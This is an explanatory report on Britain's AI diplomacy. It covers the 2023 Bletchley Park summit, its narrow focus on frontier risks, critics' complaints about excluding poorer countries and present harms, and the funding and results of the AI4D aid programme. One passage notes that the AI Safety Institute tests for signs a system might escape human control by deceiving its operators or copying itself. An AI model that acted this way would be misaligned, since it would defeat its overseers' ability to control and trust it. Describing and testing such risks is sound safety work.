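# The United Kingdom's frontier-safety agenda and its development commitments in AI diplomacy

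## The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and what it agreed

The United Kingdom is known internationally for its work on the extreme risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It also funds projects that help low- and middle-income countries use AI themselves. Critics argue that British diplomacy puts possible future dangers ahead of the harms AI already causes, and leaves most of these countries out of the discussion.

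The dispute goes back to the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023, the first international summit on the risks of the most advanced AI. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted it at Bletchley Park, the Second World War codebreaking site north of London. About 150 people took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, a smaller group agreed a plan for testing new models. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute that week and, with Canada and other partners, announced an aid programme called AI for Development (AI4D).

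### Scope

The summit was about "frontier AI". The UK government's introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models at the time. In 2023 that mainly meant the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023). The paper did not cover powerful systems limited to one kind of task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The summit could also consider some of these narrow systems if their capabilities were dangerous enough.

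The definition compares a model with its contemporaries rather than setting a fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score. In July 2023, four AI companies used the term for models that exceed the best existing ones. That month, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The British wording partly answers this objection, because "match or exceed" includes the best models already on sale. But a model still drops out of the definition once newer ones overtake it, even if millions of people go on using it.

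Within frontier AI, the government picked out two categories of risk:

- **Misuse**, where AI helps someone to carry out a biological or cyber attack, develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems.
- **Loss of control**, where an advanced system fails to follow the values and intentions that people meant it to have.

Misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation fell outside the summit's focus. The UK government wrote that it did not mean to minimise these issues, and that existing international processes and each country's domestic policy were the best place to address them. It pointed to work at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process. The OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 have no African members.

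The government chose these limits for this one meeting, and the same introduction defined AI safety much more broadly, as preventing and mitigating physical, psychological or economic harms from AI to individuals as well as nations. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, credited the government with defining the scope precisely. The government also wanted a small meeting, so it planned for around 100 participants and offered everyone else workshops beforehand with four British bodies, including the Royal Society, and question-and-answer sessions on social media.

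### Who attended

The official list of attendees, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), dates from the eve of the meeting and names 27 governments besides the host:

- Africa (3): Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda
- Latin America (1): Brazil
- Asia, including the Middle East and Türkiye (11): China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates
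- Europe (8): France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine
- North America and Oceania (4): Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States

The Declaration has a slightly different list of countries. It includes Chile, making two Latin American signatories, and New Zealand joined only in October 2024. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'* reported that Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda were the only African signatories. Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, and Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, attended in person.

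Companies and researchers made up much of the rest. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry and related organisations, 20 of them headquartered in the United States. The official list has 46 entries under academia and civil society. Most are British or North American, and one is the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The United Nations, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union attended as multilateral bodies, but the African Union is not on the list.

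How broad the summit was depends on the measure. A commentary on the University of Southampton's website, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), called it remarkable for including low- and middle-income countries in the "Global South". A week after the summit, the science ministry told MPs in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. India and China, home to more than a third of humanity, account for most of that population. Three of Africa's 54 states attended.

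The invitation to China was the most disputed. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, criticised it, and Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers (Henshall and Gordon, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, at the opening session, and both countries signed the Declaration that day. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired one of the roundtables.

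In the speech, Wu raised the position of smaller and poorer states, saying that countries of any size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to Reuters. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the Chinese delegation urged more representation of developing countries in AI governance. China had its own reasons to talk of equal rights, as Washington had tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China two weeks earlier. Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Henshall and Gordon that Wu was alluding to those controls.

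### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers more than the summit's agenda did. The signatories begin with AI already in use in housing, employment, education, health and justice. They list issues that need attention there, including human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy, and call all of them "critically important".

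The Bletchley Declaration uses stronger language about frontier AI. It warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. It attributes this risk to intentional misuse and problems of control, and says both arise partly because the models' capabilities are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict. The signatories are most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation amplified by frontier systems. They call understanding and addressing these risks "especially urgent".

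In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories resolve to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks and to widen it to more countries. They agree to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies in each country, with tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government. They also resolve to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier safety, and to meet again in 2024. They state that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Apart from the next meeting, no state or company took on a specific duty with a deadline, and the text leaves each country free to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

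The Declaration uses the word "inclusive" six times and refers to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It devotes half a sentence to capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI themselves. The signatories "welcome" approaches and policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" and address the development gap. They do not say who should provide or pay for this help. The frontier agenda had no budget either, but for that the governments wrote "resolve" rather than "welcome", and they gave it a research network and a series of summits to carry it forward.

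### What the participants discussed

The discussions went well beyond the two official risks. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains notes on eight roundtables, which Britain published as chair of the summit and not as statements of its own policy. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. Its members concluded that current models posed no existential risk, that the evidence could not rule one out for future models, and that governments might consider restricting or even pausing some development. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired a roundtable on AI in society, whose members judged that known frontier AI already posed an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality.

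Participants in several discussions raised the subject of poorer countries. Those in the session on national policy saw a particular need to build capacity across governments, perhaps with shared resources, and to address the digital divide. Those discussing international cooperation set three priorities for the next 12 months, one of which was to share AI's benefits in ways that narrow global inequalities. The scientists asked for "geographical and linguistic inclusion".

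In the UK government's overall summary, participants said that developing countries may have little access to the technology needed to build AI but will still feel its effects. They also wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. As a next step, they encouraged governments to "consider what additional steps may be taken". The government also listed eight more ambitious ideas to take up at later summits, including putting companies' voluntary commitments into law and presuming in some circumstances that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe. The last idea on the list was equity, meaning sharing the benefits and protecting people from the harms.

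Every invited country did have a formal role in the "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which all of them welcomed. Britain commissioned it from a group of academics under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. An advisory panel with representatives of the participating countries was to guide the report, which would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

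### The agreement on testing

The meeting on 2 November was smaller. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as the European Union, ten countries and ten companies. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. China took no part, nor did India or any African or Latin American state.

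The participants agreed that frontier models should be tested for dangerous capabilities both before and after release. Governments would build up their own ability to test, work towards shared methods, and share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. For a country outside the group, the promise to share results was the main practical benefit. The group also agreed to aim, "as appropriate", to support developing-country partners in building testing capabilities. All of this was voluntary, and most of it consisted of plans and shared ambitions.

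### The AI Safety Institute

Britain's contribution to the testing plan was the AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that Sunak announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and the public.

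The institute's first evaluations were to cover four areas. Three were close to the summit's agenda: capabilities that could help an attacker, the strength of a model's safeguards, and signs that a system might escape human control, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. The fourth was AI's effect on society, including biased outputs, privacy and trust in institutions. The institute's founding remit therefore included harms that the summit had left to other forums.

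AISI had limited powers from the start. The government wrote that it was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", which relied on a pledge by leading companies to give the Taskforce priority access. The government would ask them to extend that pledge to the institute.

The arrangement produced results for nearly three years. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers so that it could first make sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British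 Testers* (2026). The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption was short, at 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, but it showed that AISI needs the goodwill of a foreign government as well as that of the companies.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew a similar lesson in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release. It listed the lack of statutory powers over access as one of ten gaps in British policy. It also observed that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction, so a new law might not solve the problem.

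### Later summits and the network of institutes

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, the European Union and the ten countries from the Bletchley testing agreement agreed to link their safety institutes in an international network. Kenya was not among them, but it had joined by the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, and was then the only African member and the only developing country. France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025, where Britain declined to sign the final statement. India hosted another in New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland plans to host the next in Geneva in 2027.

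## Should the summit have been about frontier risk? The case for and the case against

Britain's decision to limit the Bletchley agenda to frontier AI drew objections before the summit began. Supporters argued that the most serious risks needed their own meeting. Critics complained about the guest list, the harms left off the agenda, and how few companies and countries stood to gain from AI. A good answer to one of these complaints can fail to address the others, though people often treat them as one.

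### The case for a narrow agenda

Sunak's main argument was the scale of the possible harm. In a speech on 26 October 2023, the prime minister said that people need not lose sleep over existential risk from AI, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if the risk became real, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. The UK government also argued that time was short because companies might soon release models many times more powerful than existing ones.

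Such harm could reach countries that build no frontier models. A week before the summit, Yoshua Bengio warned at Chatham House, a London think tank, that terrorists and other hostile groups could misuse AI, including for cyber attacks and biological weapons. Sumaya Nur Adan points out in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that the effects could be global if a single state fails to stop the publication of AI tools useful for building biological weapons.

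*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues that the risks of AI will probably fall hardest on states with few resources to absorb a shock. It cites a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica, which cost the economy about 2.4% of annual GDP. The attack is evidence of how exposed such countries are, but it came before ChatGPT, so we can learn little from it about how much AI adds to the risk. The paper's figures for Africa are inconsistent. It puts the cost of cybercrime there in 2021 at both $4.12 billion and 10% of GDP, but 10% of the continent's GDP was more than $200 billion.

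Another argument was that only a few firms and states needed to agree. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, wrote that a small number of companies with "access to enormous resources" were building frontier AI, and that they deserved closer scrutiny than start-ups with narrower products. Bengio said that the next generation of models would cost about a billion dollars each to train, and that only about three companies could make the chips. He argued that governments should therefore "start small" by tracking the chips and licensing the largest models, which they could do without first building a complicated global system.

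Adan, who favours wider meetings, fairly sets out the diplomatic version of this argument, which is that a small group of similar countries reaches agreement faster and others may adopt the result later. The European Union's data protection law influenced legislation around the world, and more than 130 countries eventually backed a minimum tax rate first discussed in the OECD and G20.

Supporters could also say that nobody else was doing this work. Hawes and Hall (2023), in *After the Summit*, judged that international collaboration on long-term risk was "not apparently imminent in any other forum", while work on nearer harms had begun elsewhere. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Britain had not competed with other countries to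 host, so the alternative to Bletchley was no summit.

The narrow subject may have helped bring both the United States and China to the summit. Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray, writing on the University of Southampton's website, suggested, partly as a criticism, that governments could unite more easily around "nebulous long-term risks" than around divisive present problems. Michael Frank of CSIS noticed that the cybersecurity talks seemed to deal only with non-state attackers, although many American specialists worry most about China. Leaving out state hacking avoided a quarrel. It is less clear that China needed a narrow agenda to attend, since the AI governance plan Beijing had published two weeks earlier covered a broader range of subjects.

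### Who was invited

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories, who included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the International Trade Union Confederation, wrote that the "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised" and asked for an "equal seat at the table".

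The letter's signatories made all three complaints, objecting to a "closed door event", speculation about remote risks, and the influence of the corporations that build frontier systems. However, the letter was not mainly about developing countries. Its examples include workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers unfairly profiled because of their postcode. The signatories asked for places for affected communities and experts, but did not mention the governments that Britain had not invited.

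Others questioned how global the summit was. *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that Vidushi Marda, who is based in Bangalore, India, and attended for the non-profit REAL ML, asked why a global conversation included "mostly U.S. and U.K. civil society". Marda also said that civil society delegates were in the room but still found most of the important decisions "pretty opaque".

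Some barriers were practical. Hall and Ray wrote that participants from outside government learned of their places a month or less before the summit, when British visas took three weeks on average. Many people from developing countries also struggle to pay for travel to such meetings. Sebastián Lehuedé, a Cambridge researcher who also belongs to a state-funded AI research group in Chile, faulted the selection rule itself. The government had said it would invite a small number of participants "who have already done thinking in this area". He concluded on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog that representation "was never a goal underlying this summit".

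Adan argues for inclusion mainly on the grounds that it would help agreements last. AI becomes cheaper and easier to build over time, so countries with no dangerous models today may have them later, and rules written without those countries will then need their consent. Countries that help to shape an agreement are more likely to keep to it. As warnings, Adan cites two agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which both seem to have faltered because the countries left out did not trust them. Excluded states may also turn to rival groups, such as the AI study group that the BRICS countries announced in August 2023. Adan adds that these states have expertise the organisers would otherwise lack, for instance in preparing training data, and that they deserve a say in decisions that affect them.

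The British government replied that the summit was already broad. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, told Perrigo that "It's not exclusive, it's inclusive", although he was answering a question about American competition, not absent countries. Attendance is better evidence of breadth. By Hall and Ray's count, eight low- and middle-income countries took part, including India, Brazil and Nigeria. Frank listed nine participating countries outside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, including Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda. At the summit, Nigeria's minister Bosun Tijani called AI a historic opportunity for global development, according to Condia.

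This answers the charge that Bletchley was a purely Western club, though it does not help the governments that had no delegation. It also leaves Marda's criticism unanswered, because a government's delegation cannot replace independent researchers and campaigners from the same country. Hawes and Hall, who defended much of the summit, found the criticism about missing civil society groups "more difficult to disagree with".

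A broader topic would not necessarily have produced a broader guest list. India's summit in February 2026 emphasised inclusion and cooperation among developing countries, but Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, wrote that African voices were largely absent from its high-level sessions. Two African heads of state attended, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. These six countries were twice as many as at Bletchley but still a small part of the continent.

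### Which harms counted

Lehuedé's strongest objection was that misuse and loss of control did not describe what people in many countries were already experiencing. In Kenya, companies paid workers less than $2 an hour to label AI training data, some of it distressing. In South America, Indigenous communities were losing flamingo colonies and trees as mining companies used scarce water to extract lithium for electronic devices. Residents of Cerrillos, a working-class part of Santiago, Chile, were fighting a Google data centre that would have used 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. None of Lehuedé's colleagues in the Chilean group studied "rogue robots", while nearly half studied environmental problems like these.

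Most of these harms come from making AI and the devices it runs on, so no test of a finished model would detect them. The Kenyan case is also awkward for supporters of frontier safety. Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute told the Chatham House audience that workers in other countries had looked at "extremely troubling content" so that developers could build ChatGPT's safety tools. Chinasa Okolo, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who attended the summit, said the main discussions left out data labellers, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*. Eleven organisations at the summit also published their own letter, objecting that the summit had overlooked discrimination, exploitation and lost jobs.

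Liz Orembo, who works for the policy institute Research ICT Africa and helps to draft Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes two kinds of risk in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). *Model risks* come from what a system can do, while *deployment risks* depend on who uses it and where. A credit-scoring system may shut out informal workers because they have no formal records. A welfare system may give people no way to appeal. Translation software has translated the word for antibiotics as the word for insecticides. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause such harm in a country whose languages and institutions the testers never considered.

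Orembo accepts that the dangers of frontier models are "legitimate concerns" but objects that the usual remedies depend on working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and an active press. A company's published safety report, for example, may change nothing in a country without regulators and journalists to act on it.

Defenders of the summit could point to the Declaration's passages on bias, privacy and human rights, which won over some sceptics. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London who had criticised the attention given to existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by the Declaration, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, told Perrigo that the scope seemed to have widened late in the process, and welcomed the change.

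The wording shows that the signatories did not ignore present harms. But as Hawes and Hall observed, the Declaration's resolutions did not cover these harms, so the governments recognised them without agreeing to do much about them. The British government also replied that existing forums were already handling such issues. That is a reasonable reply for countries that belong to those forums, but a weak one for Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Britain had brought them to Bletchley partly because the older bodies left them out, and then referred the harms they might have wanted to discuss back to some of those bodies.

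The two kinds of risk also overlap. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Chatham House audience that understanding models better would help with both catastrophic and everyday risks. Bengio, on the same panel, gave a thumbs up.

### Who gains from AI

Even if a summit invited every country and discussed every harm, most of the profits and power from AI might still go to a few firms. Kak (2023) raised this on the second day before government leaders and company executives, and asked them to consider "safety for whom". According to *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, data, computing power, talent and capital were gathering in a small number of companies, and this was deepening global inequality "by leaps and bounds". Larger models would make it worse, because few firms control what is needed to build them.

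Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, develop the argument from the side of poorer countries. Mubarak Raji is a Nigerian lawyer, and the authors use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically marginalised. They describe a cycle of dependence:

- Countries with little computing power or data of their own adopt systems that foreign companies trained for other places, which often work badly for them.
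- The foreign companies earn the money and attract the skilled staff, so the gap widens.
- The countries where these companies are based also gain the most influence over standards and rules, which then suit their own priorities.

Countries start from very unequal positions in AI. Okolo and Raji report that 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. China and the United States together hold about 84% of AI patents, and the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. China's share shows that the divide is not simply between the West and everyone else.

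The usual reply is that safety work protects everyone, including people who gain little from AI. Wiaterek and her co-authors go further and argue that safety is a condition for development. They expect trust to matter as much for AI as it did for M-PESA, a mobile payment service that Kenyans adopted because they trusted it to be secure. They also cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced power, as an example of what happens when a country imports technology without attention to local risks.

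The reply works well for the gravest dangers. If testers in London find that a model would help someone make a pathogen, and the developer fixes it, Malawi is safer without paying anything. M-PESA and Bataan, though, are examples of adapting technology to local conditions, which is closer to what Orembo wants than to what the summit discussed. Protection from a catastrophe also does nothing to share out income or control. *UK AI Safety Summit will Impact Global Health*, an article in the Health and Human Rights Journal, draws a comparison with health security, where critics say rich countries guarded themselves against pandemics while people in poorer ones could not get vaccines.

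The goals of safety and sharing AI's gains more widely conflict over whether developers should publish models openly, so that anyone can run and adapt them. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, reported that most people working on AI safety saw serious risks in completely open models, because they are easier to misuse. Cuéllar added that more accessible models could also help keep economic power from concentrating in a handful of companies. Adan expects countries outside the talks to be especially suspicious of rules against the spread of technology, because such rules can look like a way to hold back their economies.

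### Where the two sides part

Supporters of a small meeting believe that a few governments can act on behalf of absent countries. This is most convincing when the danger lies in the model itself and a developer can remove it before release, and least convincing for deployment risks, because the absent country has much of the information that testers would need. Some people close to the industry and the British state saw limits to this approach. Katie O'Donovan, Google's director of public policy in Britain, said at Chatham House that agreeing principles for frontier AI needed a "really inclusive conversation". Martin doubted that governments such as those of Nigeria, Brazil and India would go along with what risked looking like "an Anglo-American discussion".

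They also disagree on whether aid can replace taking part in the talks. A supporter of the AI4D programme could say that skills and computing power are worth more to a poor country than two days at Bletchley. Marda's experience gives this some support, since being in the room brought little influence. But a donor decides what to pay for, and a country that only receives aid has no vote on which risks come first. Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024) argued that British support should extend to local leadership. Orembo wants African countries to have both a seat and institutions that can produce their own evidence on safety. Okolo, in a 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, advised governments to study the terms of any partnership, because a company may offer a system cheaply for the first few years and leave the government with costs it cannot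 afford later. That warning was about companies, but governments can study a donor's terms in the same way.

The remaining dispute is whether safety and capacity-building compete for money and attention. Wiaterek and her co-authors call the choice between them a false one. Hawes and Hall saw no clear sign that the summit had held back work on more immediate harms, but they were writing only a month later. Martin defended the summit but thought that effort was limited and that governments had misdirected it before. Some years earlier, they had prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had given less attention to the ordinary software flaws behind years of data theft and disruption.

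Frontier safety and capacity-building compete for time at a two-day meeting, but over several years, how much they compete depends more on what governments fund. Orembo proposes a safety institute run through the African Union, which would pool scarce experts and test imported frontier models in African languages and conditions. Funding such an institute would support both frontier safety and capacity-building.

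## What the AI for Development programme pays for and what it has shown

AI4D is Britain's main aid programme for AI, but two foreign agencies launched it, as AI4D Africa, in 2020. They were Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, and Sweden's aid agency, Sida. Together they gave it 20 million Canadian dollars (CAD) over five years. According to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, the money paid for three AI laboratories at public universities, three centres for policy research and nearly 100 local projects.

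Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) became IDRC's partner in November 2023, the week of the Bletchley summit. The new partnership was worth more than three times as much as AI4D Africa. It also took in other work that IDRC already supported, including health projects and an index of countries' AI policies, and it later expanded to Asia. According to a British press release reprinted by the Nigerian news site Tech Economy, Britain wanted to bring the benefits of AI to the 700 million people who speak 46 African languages, and to make at least five African countries influential in the worldwide conversation on AI.

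The second goal partly answered the complaint that Bletchley had left most of Africa out. But the donors, not African governments, run the programme. Its highest body is a committee of one senior official from the FCDO and one from IDRC, according to FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), the ministry's review of the first year. Local researchers lead the projects but must follow the donors' rules. In 2025, IDRC was checking whether new Canadian restrictions on research partnerships would prevent it from funding some institutions in Asia.

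### The published sums

Britain and Canada have published several totals for AI4D, which cover different periods and donors. In 2023, Britain announced £38 million as its share of an £80 million package with Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation. IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023) gives CAD130 million for the wider group and nearly CAD70 million for the partnership with the FCDO. In June 2024, Britain and Canada added money for the Indo-Pacific (IDRC, *Combatting inequality with safe, responsible AI in the Indo-Pacific region*). The FCDO published a combined budget in 2025, and the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) lists a higher British figure.

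| Date | What the figures cover | From Britain | From IDRC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Original partnership | £38m | CAD11.2m | Nearly CAD70m |
| June 2024 | Indo-Pacific extension | CAD34.7m (about £20m) | CAD6.9m | CAD41.6m |
| April 2025 | Whole programme, 2024 to 2029 | £53m | £10.6m | £63.6m |
| February 2026 | Whole programme | £58m | Not given | Not given |

The totals are consistent. The first two rows add up to about CAD110 million. IDRC reported this total as CAD100 million in 2024 and later as "more than CAD100 million". At the exchange rate used for the extension, £63.6 million is also about CAD110 million.

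Britain's own share is less clear. The original £38 million and the £20 million extension add up to £58 million, but the FCDO's programme budget is £53 million. A likely explanation is that some of the £38 million was for work outside the partnership. If IDRC provided CAD11.2 million of nearly CAD70 million, Britain provided about £34 million. The £53 million figure is therefore safer for the programme itself.

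Britain's £53 million commitment to AI4D averages about £10.6 million a year over five years. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) budgeted £66 million in 2025/26 for AISI, the institute that tests frontier models, and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, about six times the yearly average for AI4D. In October 2026, the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is more than twice Britain's five-year commitment to AI4D, although the Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover.

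By these figures, Britain spends much more on its safety institute than on its main AI aid programme. Different ministries pay for the two, so the figures are not evidence that one took money from the other. They also don't measure which achieves more. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, by its own count, while AI4D mostly gives grants in countries where salaries are lower. AISI's work can also protect people abroad, and AI4D is only part of British aid for AI. The FCDO's wider research programme, worth up to £1 billion by 2030, has funded a model that predicts floods in South Sudan, according to the UK government's *Global Research and Technology Development approach paper 2026* (2026). South Sudan's national flood task force now uses the model.

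### What the grants pay for

The university laboratories train researchers and develop AI for local needs. In April 2025, the FCDO reported that AI4D had established 12 of them in 11 African countries, but it described two, in Nigeria and Ethiopia, as "soon to be established". Canada alone paid for another two, in Mali and Burkina Faso. The other eight were running with British support: two in Senegal and one each in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda.

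AI4D also supports policy researchers in Senegal, Kenya and South Africa, who advise governments across their regions. In the first year, people with AI4D grants helped draft the national AI strategies of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda, as well as the African Union's strategy for the continent. This is the part of the programme that best addresses the complaint about exclusion, because it helps African countries make their own rules. However, it does not give them a say in agreements other countries make among themselves, such as the testing agreement reached at Bletchley.

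Other grants pay for datasets that commercial developers might not produce. The laboratory at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana recorded people from different regions reading the same three scripts in English, so that developers can build speech software that works with Ghanaian accents. It also published labelled photographs of diseased crop leaves. Researchers in Latin America assembled ultrasound images to help people without specialist training check a pregnancy.

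Much of the remaining money supports people building AI tools. At the same Ghanaian university, a team trained a model on 25,344 recordings of mosquito wingbeats to identify species that might carry disease. The model was right 92% of the time. A South African team built air-pollution sensors for about $100 each and put the first 30 in and around Johannesburg, with plans for 120 more. Other projects include a translator from spoken English into Kenyan Sign Language and tools for yellow pepper farmers in Nigeria.

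### From a grant to a measured result

The University of Embu in Kenya used a grant from an AI4D health network to build BESHTE, a chatbot that gives advice in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Kenyan slang. Adolescents and young adults account for 40% of new HIV infections in Kenya, and stigma and lack of knowledge keep many from getting tested. The developers hoped that more young people would get tested and tell others their HIV status, and that fewer would become infected.

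The FCDO reported that 500 young people in schools and universities had used the chatbot. It gave no figures for how many then took a test, or for any change in infections. AI4D judged the project promising and gave its developers mentoring. The grant came from the programme's first phase, before Britain joined, so the 500 users are not a result of British money.

### What the annual review measured

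In its April 2025 review, the FCDO gave the programme an overall A+ for its first year, meaning it moderately exceeded expectations. It gave an A++ for helping researchers to influence policy and an A+ each for research, datasets, laboratories and new tools. It did not score the sixth area, expanding successful tools, because it had expected no results that soon. This appears to be the only review published so far, although the programme is in its third year.

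| Measure, April 2024 to March 2025 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New policies or regulations informed by AI4D evidence | 11 | 11 |
| Working papers and conference papers | 10 | 19 |
| New or improved datasets | 3 | 6 |
| Graduate students supported | 10 | 19 |
| AI tools for health | 47 | 57 |
| People reached by AI tools | 1,100 | 1,100 |

The first five rows count activity. They are good evidence that the programme spent its money on what it promised, but a dataset or a paper may help nobody. Some targets were also easy to beat, and the reviewers recommended more realistic ones. The officials who run the programme led the review, and a colleague from the same team checked it.

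The last row comes closest to measuring benefit, but it counts people reached, whether or not the tools helped them. All 1,100 used tools from the programme's first phase. The result matches the target exactly, probably because the FCDO was using the year to set baselines.

To measure progress on policy, the FCDO plans to count how many countries improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares what countries do to govern AI. The FCDO expected the index's second edition in 2026 and planned to report the results in its 2026/27 review. IDRC helped create the index and AI4D supports it, so an assessment by someone outside the programme would be more convincing. A better score would also not prove that AI4D caused the improvement.

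Ministers have described much larger benefits. Jenny Chapman, then the development minister, said in *Baroness Chapman's speech on transforming scientific discovery at the Global Partnerships Conference* (2026) that a chatbot from Jacaranda Health enabled millions of women in Kenya to manage the risks of pregnancy safely. The chatbot, PROMPTS, answers pregnant women's messages and picks out the urgent ones. AI4D supported Jacaranda in its first phase, and the FCDO counts PROMPTS as the programme's only fully expanded tool. In April 2025, AI4D was still designing a project to take it to new countries. Few of its Kenyan users can therefore be attributed to British funding, and Chapman gave no evidence of how the chatbot had affected their health.

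### Better evidence and an African safety laboratory

Two projects announced in Cape Town in 2025, around meetings of the G20 group of large economies, deal with gaps in the original programme. The first is the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which will test whether AI tools improve people's lives. The FCDO provides £1 million of its £2.75 million budget, according to the UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. IDRC and Community Jameel, a philanthropic organisation, also fund it.

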